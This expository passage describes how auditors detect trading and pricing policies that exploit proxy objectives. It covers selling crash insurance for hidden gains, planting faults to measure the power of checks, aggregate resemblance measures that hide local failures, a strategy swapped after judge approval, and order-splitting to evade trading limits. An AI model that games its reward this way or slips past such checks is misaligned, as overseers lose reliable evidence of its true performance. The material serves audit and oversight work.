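Suppose the auditor doesn't know that the policy under audit is the version that sells crash insurance. The reference is the honest version, which earns 0.04% a day. The year has no crash, so the policy earns 0.05% a day, never breaches the equity cap or the loss limit, and has no drawdown. In this simplified log, 250 identical daily gains would look suspicious at once, but in a real policy's log, returns from ordinary holdings could mask them.

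A count of zero loss-limit breaches is a reason for suspicion, because a policy that sells crash insurance never breaches the limit in a year without a crash. Suppose 5% of policies sell it and all the others have an independent 1% chance of exceeding the limit each day. A count of zero in such a year then raises the probability of insurance selling from 5% to 39%. The lack of a drawdown adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same quiet year explains both it and the zero count.

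The auditor then lowers the equity cap from 50% to 40%. This policy's income doesn't come from equities, so its return stays the same. Following the decision table, the auditor next inspects the holdings and finds the sold options. The auditor bans option sales and runs the frozen policy again. It now holds only cash and earns nothing, while the reference still earns 0.04%. A new policy, trained the same way but under the ban, also earns 0.04%. Honest trading is therefore still possible under the ban, and the extra 0.01% came from selling options.

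This establishes the proxy gain and its dependence on the options, but the true loss depends on how often crashes happen. With one crash in 2,500 days, the policy's long-run average is 0.034%, below the reference's. The two averages are equal if the probability p of a crash on any day satisfies

0.05% × (1 − p) − 40% × p = 0.04%

which gives about one crash in 4,000 days, or 16 years. If crashes are rarer than that, the policy earns more on average than the reference, and one year's log can't settle the question. But a 40% loss would cross the owner's 10% drawdown threshold whenever it came. The auditor can therefore report a policy that beats the reference only by selling options and that would cross the threshold in a crash. If the rulebook says so, the firm must suspend option sales until the owner decides whether to accept that risk.

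### Planting known faults

The probabilities above depend on each check's power and false alarm rate. An auditor can estimate both by planting faults in some test cases, leaving others unchanged, and counting how many of each kind the check flags.

In their September 2026 audit, Zeng and colleagues tested their diagnostics by corrupting one part of the decision process at a time, without training new policies. They divide a policy's shortfall against a near-optimal reference into an information gap, caused by what the policy can't observe, and a decision gap, which arises when the policy chooses a worse action than its own information supports. They also test whether a recommended trade is still worthwhile given what the policy does next.

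| Planted fault | Expected result | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide what past signals reveal, then choose the best action on what remains | Information gap only | Information gap 0.180, decision gap 0 |
| Keep all the information, but don't trade when trading is best | Decision gap only | Information gap 0, decision gap 0.492 |
| Choose the right action now, then follow the worst possible rule | The trade no longer pays off | 97.8% of the expected advantage reversed |

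The diagnostics gave the expected result each time. But a policy that makes the best use of what it observes has no decision gap by definition, so the first result mainly confirms that the program calculates the gaps correctly. Zeng and colleagues note that these tests don't identify what in training causes a fault.

Mao and colleagues planted a different fault. In their system, a model judge approves a strategy before the system stores the final version. In 14 of 30 runs, the researchers swapped the strategy after approval but before storage. An identity check caught all 14 swaps and did not interfere with the other 16 runs. Without the check, the system stored all 14 substitutes as final.

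A check can score perfectly in a small trial and still make errors. At 95% confidence, detecting 14 out of 14 cases is consistent with a power as low as 81%, and raising no false alarms in 16 cases is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 17%. These bounds are too pessimistic for an identity check, which catches almost any substitution by design, but not for a check that depends on market conditions. If both rates were at those limits and 5% of policies exploited their proxies, only 20% of flagged policies would be exploiting theirs.

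The estimated power also applies only to faults like the planted ones. For the portfolio, an auditor could plant option sales covering 5%, 10% and 20% of the portfolio's value to find the smallest share that the check detects. The auditor should also include harmless changes, such as a slower rebalancing rule that doesn't exploit the proxy, to estimate the false alarm rate, because a check that flags every change would detect every planted fault.

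### Good averages that hide local failures

An auditor could combine the checks into one overall measure, such as how closely a policy's behaviour resembles that of an approved policy. In July 2026, Zhu and Chang tested such measures with a simulated hotel in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*. Automatic editors adjusted a table of room prices, guided by summaries of how those prices differed from a benchmark policy's across 12 combinations of time, remaining rooms and market conditions. The editors had no access to the revenue or to the benchmark's price in any particular situation.

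Zhu and Chang measure the distance between two policies by adding up the absolute differences in how often they charge each price. The distance is 0 if the policies have identical mixes of prices and 2 if they have no price in common. Suppose the benchmark charges $100 in quiet weeks and $200 in busy weeks, with equal numbers of each, and another policy does the reverse. Both charge each price half the time, so the distance is 0 overall but 2 when calculated week by week.

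The final test used 5,000 booking episodes that had played no part in choosing the policies.

| Policy | Overall distance | Average distance per episode | Revenue per available room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, one fixed price | 1.153 | 1.153 | $102.75 |
| Benchmark | 0 | 0 | $108.75 |
| Language-model editor | 0.266 | 0.609 | $108.47 |
| Tree-search editor | 0.214 | 0.766 | $98.91 |
| Guided search with a larger budget | 0.074 | 0.746 | $99.70 |
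| Language-model editor with shuffled summaries | 0.294 | 0.919 | $94.30 |

The two search methods rank best by overall distance, but both earned less than the policy they started from. If resemblance is the proxy and revenue is the true objective, this is a proxy gain and a true loss. Comparing policies on the situations the benchmark encountered doesn't correct the ranking, since the tree search still scores much better than the language-model editor (0.328 compared with 1.197). Distance per episode correctly ranks the editor ahead of both searches, but it wrongly ranks the searches above the starting policy.

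The shuffled summaries were a placebo that looked normal but attached each error to the wrong combination of conditions. The overall distance hardly changed, while revenue collapsed. This control used 10 restarts of the search, compared with 125 in the main run, but five restarts with correct summaries had already reached $105.50, so having fewer restarts probably explains little of the collapse. Zhu and Chang tested only one simulator and one benchmark, and the benchmark may not be the best possible policy.

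A count of failing policies can mislead in the same way. When Zeng and colleagues gave trading policies the last eight signals instead of only the current one, the number that counted as wrongly inactive fell from 49 to 38 out of 50, but the average advantage they missed did not fall (0.243 before and 0.252 after). An auditor should therefore report each check separately, with the size of any failure and the market conditions in which it occurred, because a portfolio that passes nine checks out of ten may have failed the only one that simulated a crash.

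### Rules and proposals in finance

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance covers validating models before use, comparing their outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor them. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

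The guidance applies to conventional AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI. Its note on scope doesn't define "agentic", so it is unclear whether the guidance covers a learned policy that trades without human approval. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the regulators that issued the guidance, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

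The European Union has binding rules for algorithmic trading, in its securities law MiFID II and a technical standard called RTS 6. A non-binding briefing from the European Securities and Markets Authority, ESMA (2026), explains how supervisors should apply them. Firms must have hard blocks that stop orders outside preset limits on price, value and volume. A limit that a trader can override doesn't count as a hard block. ESMA also recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold.

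A program can evade such limits by splitting a large order into smaller ones. If the maximum is 1,000 shares, it can send an order for 5,000 as ten orders of 500, and each will pass. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply the limits to the original order as well as its parts. Firms that use another company's algorithm should also be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, and ESMA lists retraining among the changes that should make them consider retesting. Many small adjustments can also add up to an untested material change. Each year, the firm's risk managers must assess its compliance, and senior management must approve the result. However, the required stress test measures whether systems can cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months, so passing it provides no evidence about whether a policy exploits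 its objective. The EU's AI Act adds little because its list of high-risk uses does not currently include algorithmic trading.

None of these order limits covers the objective the policy was trained on. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that a policy can exploit its reward without breaking any trading rule. They propose that firms review, approve and record every version of the reward function, as they do for other risk policies. The law does not require this, and Aldridge and Krawciw still treat the 2011 American guidance as current.

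The idea also applies to systems that decline suspicious payments, where the reward depends on the cost of missing a fraud and the cost of refusing an honest customer. Suppose a missed fraud costs $100 and a wrongful refusal costs $20, but the training objective counts the refusal as only $5. The system does best on its objective by declining any payment with a fraud probability above 5/105, or 4.8%. With the true cost, the cut-off would be 20/120, or 16.7%. A reviewer could find this error before deployment by comparing the refusal cost in the objective with the true cost.
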